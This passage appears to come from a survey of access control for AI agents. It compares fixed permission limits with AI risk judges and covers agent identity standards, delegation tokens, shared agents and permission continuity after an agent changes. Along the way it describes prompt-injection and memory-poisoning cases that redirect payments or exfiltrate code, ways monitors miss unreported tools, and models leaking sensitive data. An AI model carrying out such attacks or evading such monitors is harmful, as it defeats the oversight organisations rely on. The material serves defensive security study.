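Fixed rules form a floor of protections that always apply. On top of them, an AI reasoning engine assesses who is asking, what they are working on, how sensitive the data is and how they have behaved recently. It then allows the action, denies it or issues a challenge, which might require the user to give a reason, touch a security key or get a manager's approval. Valente and Zalewski call this engine the "ceiling", but unlike Silverlock's ceiling, it does not set a fixed maximum.

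A language model would often be too slow to investigate every request from scratch, so the system uses AI to extract many of the facts in advance from staff records, project assignments and documents. Fast checks use these facts when a request arrives, while slower analysis looks for patterns, such as somebody opening far more files than their colleagues.

In the paper's example, an agent called SalesGenie is allowed to read sales reports but tries to open a highly confidential strategy document. The older BeyondCorp checks would allow this, because the agent and the user both have valid credentials. Beyond Zero finds that the user works only on financial services accounts in one region and has recently tried to open other unrelated material. Policy requires a matching work assignment for documents this sensitive, and the user has none. The user must therefore confirm that they intended the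 request and get approval from the team that owns the document. When the user fails these challenges and a slower analysis finds more evidence, the system restricts the user's access more broadly, a step the paper calls containment.

In this example, access ultimately depends on a rule about work assignments, which ordinary software could enforce if the records were accurate. AI works out what the document is and who normally uses it, and examines the user's other activity. Relying on the rule makes the outcome more predictable than if AI decided who gets access, but an out-of-date assignment could block somebody who is doing their job.

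Under Beyond Zero, permissions expand or contract with what a person or agent needs at the moment, and passing a challenge can loosen a containment. The Agent Access Model instead requires an agent that needs more permissions to start again.

### What smaller permissions cost

Silverlock argues that fewer permissions leave less to judge. An engine that infers the agent's intent may rely on text an attacker has written, but a removed permission stays removed however persuasive that text is. Valente and Zalewski argue that fixed policies cannot keep up with a changing organisation, where the same request may be routine from one person and alarming from another.

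Neither paper reports a trial of its architecture, and no trial compares the two. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) says that early prototypes and deployments inside Google have improved detection of access abuse, but it gives no figures. However, related experiments indicate where each approach is likely to lose useful work.

Of the earlier systems, FIDES has the most relevant tests. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built it at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). FIDES labels data much as CaMeL does, and the model's context takes on the labels of whatever the model reads. A policy can then block emails to outsiders once the context contains secret data. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. It also keeps some tool results in variables, as CaMeL does, so that they don't reduce the agent's permissions.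 With policy checks on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o.

Labels that can only become stricter tend to spread, a problem known as label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it in over 9,000 abstract tasks in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one, which indicates how much work a strict policy might block. Routing everything through a central orchestrator raised that share. With 4 sensitive calls out of 20, it was about five percentage points higher than in an ideal network where agents communicated directly.

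Using more agents helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them, but no arrangement removed the problem. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to declassify data. The simulation involved no language models, so it does not show how many real tasks would fail. The loss could be larger under the Agent Access Model. Its restrictions apply to the whole task, so moving the sensitive reads to one subagent would not preserve the permissions of the others.

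Coarse tracking can also restrict an agent because of data that had no effect on its output. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on 140 control cases in which the tracked data did not affect the output, and FIDES flagged 94 of them. The paper proposes a competing tracker, which flagged one. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flow into a tool call and drops the labels of the rest. With one small model, this removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes, so it gives up some of the certainty that makes fixed labels attractive.

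### What smarter decisions cost

A judge can make exceptions that a fixed rule cannot, but its errors are harder to predict, which was a common objection when the Beyond Zero paper appeared. InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* reports practitioners' concern that probabilistic decisions are harder to test and audit. It also quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design company Canva, who calls the paper "aspirational".

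Adjusting a judge's threshold usually reduces one kind of error but increases another. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) studied guardrails that look for signs that outside text caused an agent's action. These guardrails can raise false alarms because outside text can also influence actions the user has authorised. When the researchers set the threshold high enough to avoid every false alarm in their tests, one model's guardrail missed 75% of the unauthorised actions and another's missed 62.5%.

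Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, show how a risk score can hide a serious warning. Their system combines fixed rules with a score from 0 to 100:

risk = 0.35 × prompt risk + 0.25 × user risk + 0.20 × compliance risk + 20 × (1 − trust)

The system refuses a request that scores above 75. Suppose a request has the maximum prompt risk of 100, a user risk of 40, a compliance risk of 80 and a trust of 0.7. Its score is 35 + 10 + 16 + 6 = 67, so it passes this test and only the fixed rules can stop it.

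In tests on 2,000 synthetic requests, adding the policy and risk engine to access control that already separated organisations raised the share of attacks prevented by 2.3 percentage points. It wrongly denied about 4% of legitimate requests, and some data theft still succeeded in every configuration. In a separate AgentDojo test, Ali and colleagues replayed recorded calls using only fixed rules. The rules blocked 88.9% of the attackers' goals that would have changed something and left 91 of 97 user tasks unaffected.

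Even an excellent judge will miss some leaks if it sees only one run at a time. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers ten o'clock when the user is busy with an ordinary meeting, and eleven o'clock when the user is busy with a confidential interview. Each offer is acceptable on its own, but the choice between them reveals why the user is busy. Eight of nine language models approved every step when they saw one run at a time, and the ninth rarely objected. When the models saw both runs together, eight detected the problem every time.

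Pandey and colleagues prove that no monitor that looks at one run at a time can catch such leaks without also flagging some innocent runs. The ratchet can prevent the leaks by blocking all disclosure after the calendar read, but then the assistant cannot offer any time. A better option is to show the assistant only which slots are free.

### Using both

As Silverlock notes, the two designs are compatible if the fixed limits come first. An action would run only if the task still has permission for it and the judge allows it. The judge could refuse or challenge an action but never restore a permission. In the reconciliation example, even if the planted memo persuaded the judge to approve the support case, the call would still fail. The judge would still be useful for requests within the limits, such as an unusually large ledger query.

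This arrangement rules out part of what Beyond Zero offers. A user who passed a challenge could allow a risky action that the ceiling already covers, but could not raise the ceiling. The combination also blocks any action that either part would block, so it may block more legitimate work than either part alone.

*Jev-Guard* (2026) combined explicit scope rules with either a guard that follows an editable tree of policies or a more flexible general language-model judge. No attacker fully reached a goal under either combination. Agents completed 57 of 64 normal tasks (89.06%) with the judge and 51 (79.69%) with the policy-tree guard, but the judge took longer to review actions, at 4.80 seconds per task compared with 1.33.

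The evidence is stronger against relying on a model's judgment alone. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) compared external enforcement with models that had only instructions in their prompts and approved their own actions. External enforcement let through 7.7% of attempted bypasses, while the models let through 89.8%. External enforcement also left 11.1% of harmless cases undone, compared with 3.3% for the models. That second difference is uncertain because the two systems were tested on different samples, with only 54 and 30 harmless cases respectively. The difference in bypasses is too large for the sampling to explain easily. Beyond Zero would be less exposed than those models because it has a minimum set of fixed rules.

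*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) illustrates why a graded control also needs a hard limit. Its agents pay for permissions by the minute from a budget, which encourages them to request access late and return it early. In a worked example with invented prices, an agent fixing a software build held write access for 6 minutes instead of 20. Later, a planted instruction led an agent to collect private code, and the budget let it hold access to eight private repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes each. Only the hard limit, which forbade combining private reads with public writes, stopped the agent from publishing the code.

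Fixed limits still depend on somebody recognising which data is protected. If policy had classed the settlement report and the ledgers as ordinary data, the support operation would have stayed open and the planted memo could have worked. Organisations with millions of documents may well use AI to classify them, as Beyond Zero does, and the ratchet would then reliably apply its rule to labels that a model had guessed and that could be wrong.

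## Agent identity: who acted, and for whom

Silverlock's ceiling on the agent's permissions depends partly on which actions both the clerk and the agent service may take, so the access engine must identify the clerk and the service. If the agent borrows the clerk's login, the engine can identify neither, because the bank's log would record the agent's payment as the clerk's. NIST therefore recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the person or system that operates it.

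### Five questions behind one name

"Who made this payment?" can mean at least five things:

| Question | Answer for one payment | Use of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which running instance? | Run 58, started at 09:58 | Stopping the run and finding its log |
| Which agent service? | The finance team's invoice agent | Setting permissions and keeping a history |
| Which model and configuration? | The model version, instructions and tools | Finding other agents with the same fault |
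| Which operator? | The finance systems team | Repairing the agent and answering for it |
| Which principal? | The clerk | Checking whose authority the payment used |

Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for a task. The table suggests using both: a lasting identifier for the service, which may operate for several years, and a temporary one for each run, which may last ten minutes.

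According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), an agent's identity today is often just a client ID, the label a program receives when it registers with a login system. A client ID doesn't describe the model or its limits. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives a case where this matters. A doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can't process video, but the portal treats it as able to do whatever the doctor can. The agent produces a diagnosis without a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat. If the login had described the agent's limits, the portal could have asked for a human review.

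A displayed name is easy to fake because an agent or its developer can choose it. A verified credential lets a service check that the sender holds a secret tied to a registered identity, but the registration may establish very little. The white paper warns about a method used with MCP that lets any program register and get credentials automatically. A program could register as "Invoice Agent" and prove on every later visit that it is the same program, without anyone knowing who runs it. The TrustFork tests showed that even a well-checked identity is no evidence that an agent's advice is sound.

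An agent's identity can also outlast its permissions. The invoice agent could keep one identifier for three years while each of its tokens expires after thirty seconds. When the company retires the agent, cancelling its current tokens is not enough, because its registration may survive in other systems and an attacker could use it to get back in. South recommends removing the registration and every permission attached to it. The audit log should still keep the old identifier, and the company should never reuse it, because a new agent would then inherit the old agent's record.

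### Proving which program is running

The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a standard for giving running programs an identity without a stored password. When the invoice agent starts, software called SPIRE checks it against the company's records of its machines and programs. If the agent matches, SPIRE issues a short-lived signed document that names it. The agent and the accounting system can use these documents to verify each other. SPIRE renews them automatically, so nobody has to leave a long-lived key in a configuration file.

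The document establishes that a program the company registered as its invoice agent is running on infrastructure the company controls, but not whom the agent is working for or whether a planted email has redirected it. It is also less useful outside the company. As South points out, SPIFFE depends on control of the infrastructure, and a paper supplier cannot inspect its customer's servers.

### A token that names two agents

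*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), the internet standard RFC 8693, adds the principal, the party the agent acts for. It distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the agent gets a token that identifies only the clerk, so the accounting system cannot tell the agent from the clerk. With delegation, the token names the clerk as the subject and the agent as the actor.

Suppose the clerk asks a finance assistant to pay an invoice, and the assistant hands the job to a payment agent:

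1. The company's authorization server, which issues its tokens, gives the assistant a token with the clerk as subject and the assistant as actor.
2. The assistant passes the job and the token to the payment agent.
3. The payment agent sends the server that token along with a credential of its own, and asks for a token that works at the payments service.
4. The server checks both credentials against its policy and issues a new token.

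In simplified form, the new token contains:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "clerk",
  "aud": "payments-service",
  "scope": "create-payment",
  "exp": "10:05",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "finance-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" names the current actor, and the one nested inside it names the previous actor. Each field proves less than it might seem to:

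| Field | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (iss) | Which server vouches for the token | Whether that server checked carefully |
| Subject (sub) | Whose authority the token draws on | Whether the clerk asked for this payment |
| Audience (aud) | Where the token should work | What the service will do with the request |
| Scope | The kind of action it permits | The payee and the amount |
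| Expiry (exp) | When the token stops working | Whether somebody has cancelled it already |
| Outer actor | Which agent the server issued it to | Whether planted text has misled that agent, or a thief now has the token |
| Inner actor | Which agent the server recorded earlier | Whether that agent passed on the clerk's request accurately |

Auditors can use the nested record, but under the standard the payments service must base access decisions only on the main fields and the current actor, because earlier actors are "informational only". If the company discovered that an attacker had taken over the finance assistant, the authorization server would have to refuse the exchange in step 3, because the payments service could not refuse the token on that ground. Cancelling the assistant's token after the exchange might not invalidate the new one, since the standard does not tie the new token's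 validity to the old one's.

The record is also only as reliable as the server that writes it. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* points out that the nested entries are not individually protected, so they do not by themselves prove that the handovers happened in the recorded order.

Engineers have proposed fixes through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to record a chain of actors, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and how strongly they verify it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors across different tokens. Both are drafts in progress and may never become standards. The first, from June, expires on 17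 December 2026, and the second, from April, had an expiry date of 1 November.

Neither a subject field nor a perfect chain of actors proves that the clerk wanted this particular payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South describes, adds signed records called mandates. An intent mandate records the user's general instruction, and a cart mandate records approval of a specific purchase. If the user has authorised a task in advance, the agent may create the cart mandate itself, provided the purchase meets the intent mandate's conditions. The mandates are then evidence only of the user's general instruction, so somebody still has to check that the purchase fits it.

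### Convincing an outside service

An outside service may have no reason to trust the company's authorization server. South and colleagues propose authenticated delegation, which lets a third party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the action.

The clerk would log in through an OpenID provider, a service such as Google that confirms people's identities to other websites. The clerk would then register the agent there and sign a delegation token. That token refers to two others, one identifying the clerk and one describing the agent, and it sets the agent's limits and when they expire. A supplier's website could check all three tokens before accepting an order.

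In RFC 8693, a server records the delegation, while in this framework, the clerk signs it. The signature is stronger evidence of the delegation, as long as only the clerk controls the signing key. But neither a signature nor a click on "allow" proves that the clerk read the terms. The framework is a proposal without measured results, and its conference version, *Position* (2025), argues for the approach.

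Identifying an agent also doesn't settle who is legally responsible for its actions. In a case South and colleagues discuss, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, but the judge found the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its digital infrastructure. A signed delegation would be more useful in a dispute over whether an agent worked for the company or had exceeded its authority.

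A delegation can also be genuine but out of date, for example if the clerk signs one in the morning and moves to another department at noon. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking each action an agent takes against the organisation's current record of what its human employees and agents may do. Before issuing a single-use credential, the system would also reserve the amount against a per-transaction limit and a total limit. The total limit would stop several agents from overspending together, which AgentCap's delegation rule does not do.

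### When agents contact each other

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) uses identity to control which agents may contact each other. A central Provider keeps a register of users and agents. An outside service first confirms that each user is a real person, and the user then registers agents under names such as "alice@company.com:calendar_agent". The user's signature ties the agent's name to its keys and its device.

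Alice also writes a contact policy for her agent. One rule might let calendar agents at her company contact it, with a budget of ten one-time keys each. When Bob's calendar agent tries to arrange a meeting, the Provider checks the policy and gives Bob's agent one key. The two agents use that key to set up a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, and then communicate directly. If each token allowed 20 requests, Bob's agent could make at most 200 before Alice had to renew its budget.

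These limits matter because the identity remains valid if an attacker takes over Bob's agent. Syros and colleagues also consider an agent that shares its keys with an unregistered copy of itself. The copy can then present the original's credentials, so the keys identify whoever holds them rather than a particular running program. Alice can block Bob's agent in her policy, but only Bob can deactivate it.

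Syros and colleagues tested SAGA on scheduling meetings, submitting expense reports and collaborating on documents. They report that it added minimal delay and did not reduce the amount of work completed. In arguing that SAGA is secure, they assume that nobody steals a user's login and that the Provider follows the rules. A follow-up, *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026), examines faulty and malicious participants.

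### Where standards and products stand

NIST has not yet chosen a recommended design. Booth and colleagues list OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE as candidates, along with SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems. Their project covers agents inside organisations and leaves untrusted outside agents for later. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, says the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has published a summary of them on the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the paper used "AI". NIST is still collecting comments and describes a demonstration as a possibility.

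Companies are already offering systems to manage agents' identities, without waiting for NIST. South's examples include Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and a product from Okta, which let organisations approve, find and audit agents much as they do employees' accounts. These systems don't work together well, so an agent that operates across several companies might need a separate identity in each.

Another proposal, Web Bot Auth, lets an agent sign its requests to websites, and South reports that Cloudflare and other web companies support it. The signature identifies the platform that runs the agent, not the person it works for. A shop could use it to tell a known platform's agent from an anonymous bot, but would need another way to check that the customer had authorised a purchase. NIST expects consumer agents to be harder to manage than company ones, because a shop has little control over a visiting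 agent's identity and may mistake the agent for a person if it uses the customer's password.

### An agent shared by Alice and Bob

The example token has one subject, but teams also share agents. South notes that no popular protocol supports this. Suppose Alice, a finance manager, and Bob, a clerk, use the same agent in a chat channel:

| Permission | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Yes | Yes |
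| Read payroll | Yes | No |
| Read stock records | No | Yes |
| Enter a payment | No | Yes |
| Approve a payment | Yes | No |

If the agent always uses Alice's authority, it may post salaries in the channel when Bob asks why staff costs rose. South gives a similar example with a chief financial officer. Using Bob's authority would expose stock records to Alice and prevent the agent from helping her with payroll. The agent could switch to the authority of whoever asks, but everybody in the channel would still see the answer. Combining both people's permissions would be worse, because the agent could then both enter and approve a payment, steps the company had deliberately divided between two people.

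An alternative is to let the agent do only what Alice and Bob may both do. South observes that agents have no standard way to find this overlap. Limiting the agent to it would prevent the salary leak if the agent had no other source of payroll data. But the overlap here contains only invoices, so Alice couldn't ask about payroll even in a private message. Adding a trainee with no access to invoices would leave the agent with access to nothing.

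The overlap can also fail to protect information. If the agent helped Alice with payroll and remembers the figures, it can repeat them to Bob without opening the payroll system again. Even when Alice and Bob are both allowed to read a supplier's bank details, the agent should not send those details to another supplier.

Permission to read information is therefore different from permission to share it. As *Loose Lips* (2026) explains, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, payroll can properly share a salary with Alice, but her agent can't properly share it with the whole channel.

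*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make this distinction at work. In each of 125 simulated scenarios, an employee asked an agent to write to a colleague or an outsider. In the standard version, the agent was allowed to read four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not receive, so access control alone could not have prevented a leak.

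| Model and instructions | Scenarios with any leak | Sensitive items disclosed | Needed items conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5, told to withhold sensitive information | 21.3% | 9.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5, told to consider who should receive each item | 22.1% | 9.0% | 84.9% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked in the fewest scenarios of the nine models, but it also left out nearly half of the information recipients needed. Both sets of privacy instructions made GPT-5 safer but less useful. Ordinary pressure from users made it leak more. When users listed sources for the agent to consult, without removing the sensitive ones, the share of scenarios with a leak nearly doubled, and the agent conveyed less of what recipients needed.

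The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. Fu and colleagues used language models to simulate the office tools and judge the leaks, and the judge's labels matched human labels 83% to 91% of the time. The benchmark gives each agent one user, so it does not measure leaks from shared agents. Alice and Bob's agent would have to make the same judgment for several readers at once, which is probably no easier.

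A better design would treat reading and sharing as separate decisions. Each request would run as its own task, with the authority of the person who asked and no memory from other people's tasks. Before posting the result, software outside the model would check whether everyone in the channel may receive it. Bob's question about staff costs would go to Alice, whose task could calculate the total and ask her to release it. The log would record that Bob asked for the total and that Alice agreed to release it.

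This design requires more approvals, and Alice could still make a mistake. If Bob were one of only two employees in the department, he could subtract his own salary from the total and learn his colleague's. Booth and colleagues leave open how a system should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and who may see the result.

### Accountability and the cost of being traceable

The identifiers that let an auditor trace a payment also let others track people. South and colleagues warn that an OpenID provider, which handles every login, could build a profile of a user from the services their agents visit. SAGA's Provider can observe who asks to contact whom, though it does not carry the agents' conversations. Inside a company, a log of everything the clerk's agent did also records the clerk's working day in detail.

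One remedy is a pairwise pseudonym, a different identifier for each service. The bank and the paper supplier would each recognise the invoice agent when it returned, but they couldn't match their records by its identifier. The provider could still link the two identifiers. If the agent cheated the supplier, however, the bank would have no way to know it was dealing with the same agent.

An agent can also carry a verifiable credential, a signed statement that it can disclose in part. For example, the agent could prove that it is authorized to order paper for a company without revealing which clerk asked. The service does not have to contact a central provider at each login, which reduces tracking. South and colleagues caution that such credentials need extra work to match OpenID Connect's existing support for renewal and cancellation.

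Sending a supplier the full chain of actors reveals the names of the company's internal agents and perhaps how it organises its work. RFC 8693 recommends including only necessary data in a token and allows a pseudonym for the user. Some formats proposed by Prasad and colleagues disclose only part of the chain.

For most business transactions, the sensible compromise is for the company to keep the full record and give outsiders only its verified name and a stable pseudonym for the agent. If a payment goes wrong, the supplier can report the pseudonym, and the company can use it to trace the run, the agent and the clerk. This depends on the company keeping the records and cooperating, so a bank may reasonably demand more for a large transfer. An agent that only reads public web pages may not need to identify its user.

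Changing pseudonyms often would protect privacy better, but it would also let an agent with a bad record start again under a new name. A service that considers past behaviour needs an identifier that lasts as long as the history it relies on.

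## When a changed agent is still the same agent

An identifier can stay the same for years while the agent behind it changes. The company's invoice agent might keep its name, keys and clean payment record while its developers replace the model, rewrite its instructions and connect new tools. It would still pass every credential check. The company then has to decide whether the new version should keep the old one's permissions, and whether the old record is still evidence of how the agent will behave.

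### What can change

| Part | A change to the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The provider releases a new version |
| System prompt, the developer's standing instructions | Developers add a rule about urgent invoices |
| Tools | The agent gains access to the bank feed |
| Memory | It stores a note that a supplier has changed banks |
| Learned skills, procedures it saves for reuse | It saves a faster way to match invoices to orders |
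| Subagents | An outside agent takes over reading the emails |
| Harness | An update changes which tool calls need approval |

The company may not have chosen all of these changes. A provider can replace a model without changing its name, and the agent writes its own memories and skills. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) treats what a user authorises as the model together with its harness, including memory, tools and skills, because a change to any part can alter what the agent does.

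A company uses an agent's history for accountability and as evidence of how the agent will behave, and a change to the agent casts doubt only on the second use. The audit log must keep old payments attached to the agent and its operator, whatever changes later. But past good behaviour is weaker evidence about future behaviour once the parts of the agent that produced it are gone.

### Three rules and five cases

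Under a name-based rule, an agent is the same if its registered identifier is the same. A configuration-based rule compares the agent's parts, usually through a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data does. Under a behaviour-based rule, an agent is the same if it still acts as it did before, which requires testing. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) proposes five measures for such tests: identifiability, continuity, consistency, persistence and recovery.

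Applied mechanically, the rules give these answers on whether history and permissions carry over:

| Case | Same name | Same configuration | Same behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model upgrade behind the same name | Both carry over | Neither, if the company can detect the change | Both, if the new model passes the tests |
| Memory restored after a restart | Both carry over | Both, if the memory matches the last saved state | Both, if the agent passes |
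| One agent copied into a hundred | Both, for every copy that uses the name | Both, for every copy | Both, for every copy that passes |
| New tool added | Both carry over | Neither | Both, even if no test uses the tool |
| Poisoned memory, all else unchanged | Both carry over | Neither if the hash covers memory, otherwise both | Both, unless a test triggers the planted text |

Each rule goes wrong somewhere, and all three mishandle the copies.

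Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, would consider an agent the same after a model upgrade, provided its identity, memory and own code persist. Their scheme allows the model and harness to be replaced. They moved a working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude with its memory and task history intact. Their rule is reasonable for deciding which agent should finish a half-done job, but they do not claim that the agent behaved the same after the move.

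Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested whether an agent behaves the same way when its underlying model is replaced. They gave three open-weight models the same persona, memory and rules, then pressed each to break a workplace rule in scenarios from 12 regulated fields. They ran 5,760 trials across all conditions. With the shared persona and memory, Gemma complied in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Gemma's differences from the other two were statistically significant, though only narrowly for DeepSeek. Swapping GLM and DeepSeek made no detectable difference.

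A company that replaced Gemma with GLM would have an agent with the same name and memories that broke rules about twice as often, 6.2% of the time instead of 2.9%. Asking the agent would not reveal this, because every model promised strong compliance in every run. A note telling the agent that its values were unchanged had no significant effect. These swaps were between different companies' models, so an ordinary version upgrade may change less. The runs were also all variations on only twelve basic scenarios.

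Behavioural tests can fail to tell different agents apart. In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash a 24-question test of governance decisions, and the two models' answers matched on every question. A longer test might distinguish them, but any fixed test covers only the behaviour it samples. After an upgrade, the agent's old record should count as weak evidence, and permissions that depend on its judgment should wait for new tests on the work they cover.

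**Restored memory.** A restart should normally change nothing, but restoring an old backup can make an agent repeat an action. For example, if it pays invoice 1042 at 10:05, crashes, and restarts with its memory from 10:00, it may pay the invoice again. History and permissions can carry over if the records of payments and used-up budgets are kept outside the agent's memory, where restoring a backup cannot reset them. Zhao and Zhao's migration procedure also requires the system to settle any action with an uncertain outcome before work resumes.

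If a company makes a hundred copies of an agent, they all share the same history up to the moment of copying. After that, an email may mislead one copy but not the others, so each copy needs its own identifier, linked to the shared history. Permissions are harder to handle because copied budgets add up, just as delegated ones do. The company should divide the original budget among the copies or issue new budgets.

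Zhao and Zhao point out that a stable name does not establish which copy of an agent is in charge. When their system moves an agent to another server, it first blocks the old copy, then gives the new one a higher authority number, so cooperating services reject late requests from the old copy. A stolen copy with working credentials can ignore this arrangement unless the outside services check the number or cancel the credentials. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) likewise cautions that a declared identity does not prove that two running agents are the same party for security purposes.

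When an agent that matches invoices gains an email tool, its record is still relevant to matching invoices but is little evidence of how it will use email. The email tool should need its own permission, and the old permissions need another review in case any of them is dangerous in combination with the new tool. A configuration rule that checks only the list of tools can also miss changes that an outside service makes to what an existing tool does, because the list stays the same.

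Poisoned memory can change what an agent does while its name, model and tools stay the same. Suppose a planted email leads the agent to store a note saying that the paper supplier now uses account 9902 and that nobody needs to check the register. The agent passes its tests because none of them involves that supplier, and next month it pays the wrong account. A hash that covers memory would change, but it also changes whenever the agent stores an ordinary note, so a changed hash doesn't show that the memory was poisoned.

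The note's origin and its ability to influence later actions both matter here. Zhang and Zhang recommend tracking the origin of stored text, restricting what the agent may keep, and reviewing its work before high-impact actions. Once somebody finds the note, the company should suspend the payment permission until it has restored a clean memory. After that, the record from before the poisoning is useful again because it describes the clean agent.

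### Which changes a permission can survive

Zhang and Zhang avoid the general question of sameness. They ask whether a particular grant of permission survives a particular change, which they call authorization continuity. Each grant fixes three things at the start:

- a ceiling B, the set of effects the agent may ever have under the grant;
- the permissions active at first, P₀, which must lie within B;
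- a transition envelope M, the list of kinds of change that the grant can survive.

A monitor outside the agent's control labels each relevant change as it happens: λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The grant stays alive at time t only if every label so far is on the list:

λᵢ ∈ M for every i ≤ t

Active permissions may shrink freely beneath the ceiling but grow only on evidence of a kind the grant specifies. (Under Silverlock's ratchet, they could never grow back within a task.) Either way, the monitor trims any proposed set of permissions to the ceiling:

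Pₜ = proposed permissions ∩ B

The monitor then allows an action only if the grant is still active and everything the action requests is within Pₜ. It also checks budgets, delegation limits, and whether the action fits the task's goal and phase.

Suppose the invoice agent's envelope includes notes from the supplier register but not a change of model provider. If the provider changes, the monitor suspends the grant before the agent's next action, even if that action is only reading an invoice, which the ceiling alone would allow. A note from the register does not suspend the grant, but if the note leads the agent to try to delete invoices, the ceiling blocks the deletion.

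The envelope can also cover changes outside the agent. Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change to watch: the model and instructions that control the agent's choices, its tools, its subagents, the phase of the task, untrusted text that becomes lasting input, and the safeguards around the agent. A change of phase is the easiest to overlook. A coding agent that moves from testing a change to publishing it needs a more dangerous permission, even though the agent and its tool list are the same.

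They prove that no series of changes can take the agent's effects beyond the ceilings its user has granted. For an action a in state Sₜ, the argument is a chain:

actual effects(Sₜ, a) ⊆ requested effects(a) ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ B

The proof assumes that every protected action passes through the monitor, that the agent cannot alter the monitor, and that subagents never receive more permissions than their parent had. It does not show that an action serves the user's purpose, or that two permitted actions cannot combine to leak a secret.

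The first link in the chain is the fragile one, because the monitor must have a full account of what an action will do. In a failure constructed by Zhang and Zhang, a harness loads a new network tool without reporting it to the monitor, and the agent runs a local test whose output now goes to an outside server. The monitor receives only a request for a local test, so it allows the test every time the agent asks. Even complete reporting may not be enough. Adding a software package and editing a setting might each be on the list of acceptable changes, yet together open a network connection. Zhang and Zhang call this problem compositional drift and leave it unsolved.

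The paper contains no experiment. It proposes that researchers measure how often grants remain valid after an agent changes, how often a changed agent exceeds its original permissions, how often harmless changes suspend a grant, and how often users must approve again. The last two would largely determine whether users would tolerate the system.

### When the evidence stops applying

A permission can lose its justification while the agent stays exactly as it was. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, ties permissions to the evidence behind them and separates two properties of that evidence. A test report is valid if it is genuine and in date. It is applicable only if present conditions match those it was meant to cover. Evidence e counts at time t, under conditions Xₜ, only if both hold:

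Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

Accepted evidence supports claims such as "this agent can trade safely unattended". A policy grants permissions based on those claims, up to a limit set by the principal. When a condition changes, the software uses a dependency map to find the evidence, claims and permissions that rely on it, and recalculates only those.

Shajari tried this in a prototype built on an open-source trading program with a simulated broker:

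| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A different model replaces the tested one | Permissions shrink |
| The market leaves the conditions covered by testing | The order limit falls from $10,000 to $1,000, and live trading stops |
| The market returns to those conditions | The earlier permissions return |
| The dashboard's colour theme changes | Nothing happens |

In the market test, the model, prompt, tools and credentials stayed the same and the evidence remained valid, but the agent went from trading by itself to proposing small simulated orders for a person to approve. Under a second, more risk-tolerant policy, the agent kept trading live after the same loss of evidence, with a $5,000 limit. The evidence alone therefore does not determine the permissions, and somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept.

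Withdrawing a permission does not by itself stop actions that the system has already approved. Shajari gives each version of an agent's permissions a number, called an authority epoch, which rises whenever the permissions change. If the system approves an order under epoch 41 and the order is still queued when epoch 42 begins, the gateway rejects it. In the prototype, an order approved under epoch 1 never reached the simulated broker after epoch 2 began. The check could not recall an order that a real broker had already accepted, because the broker would not track epochs.

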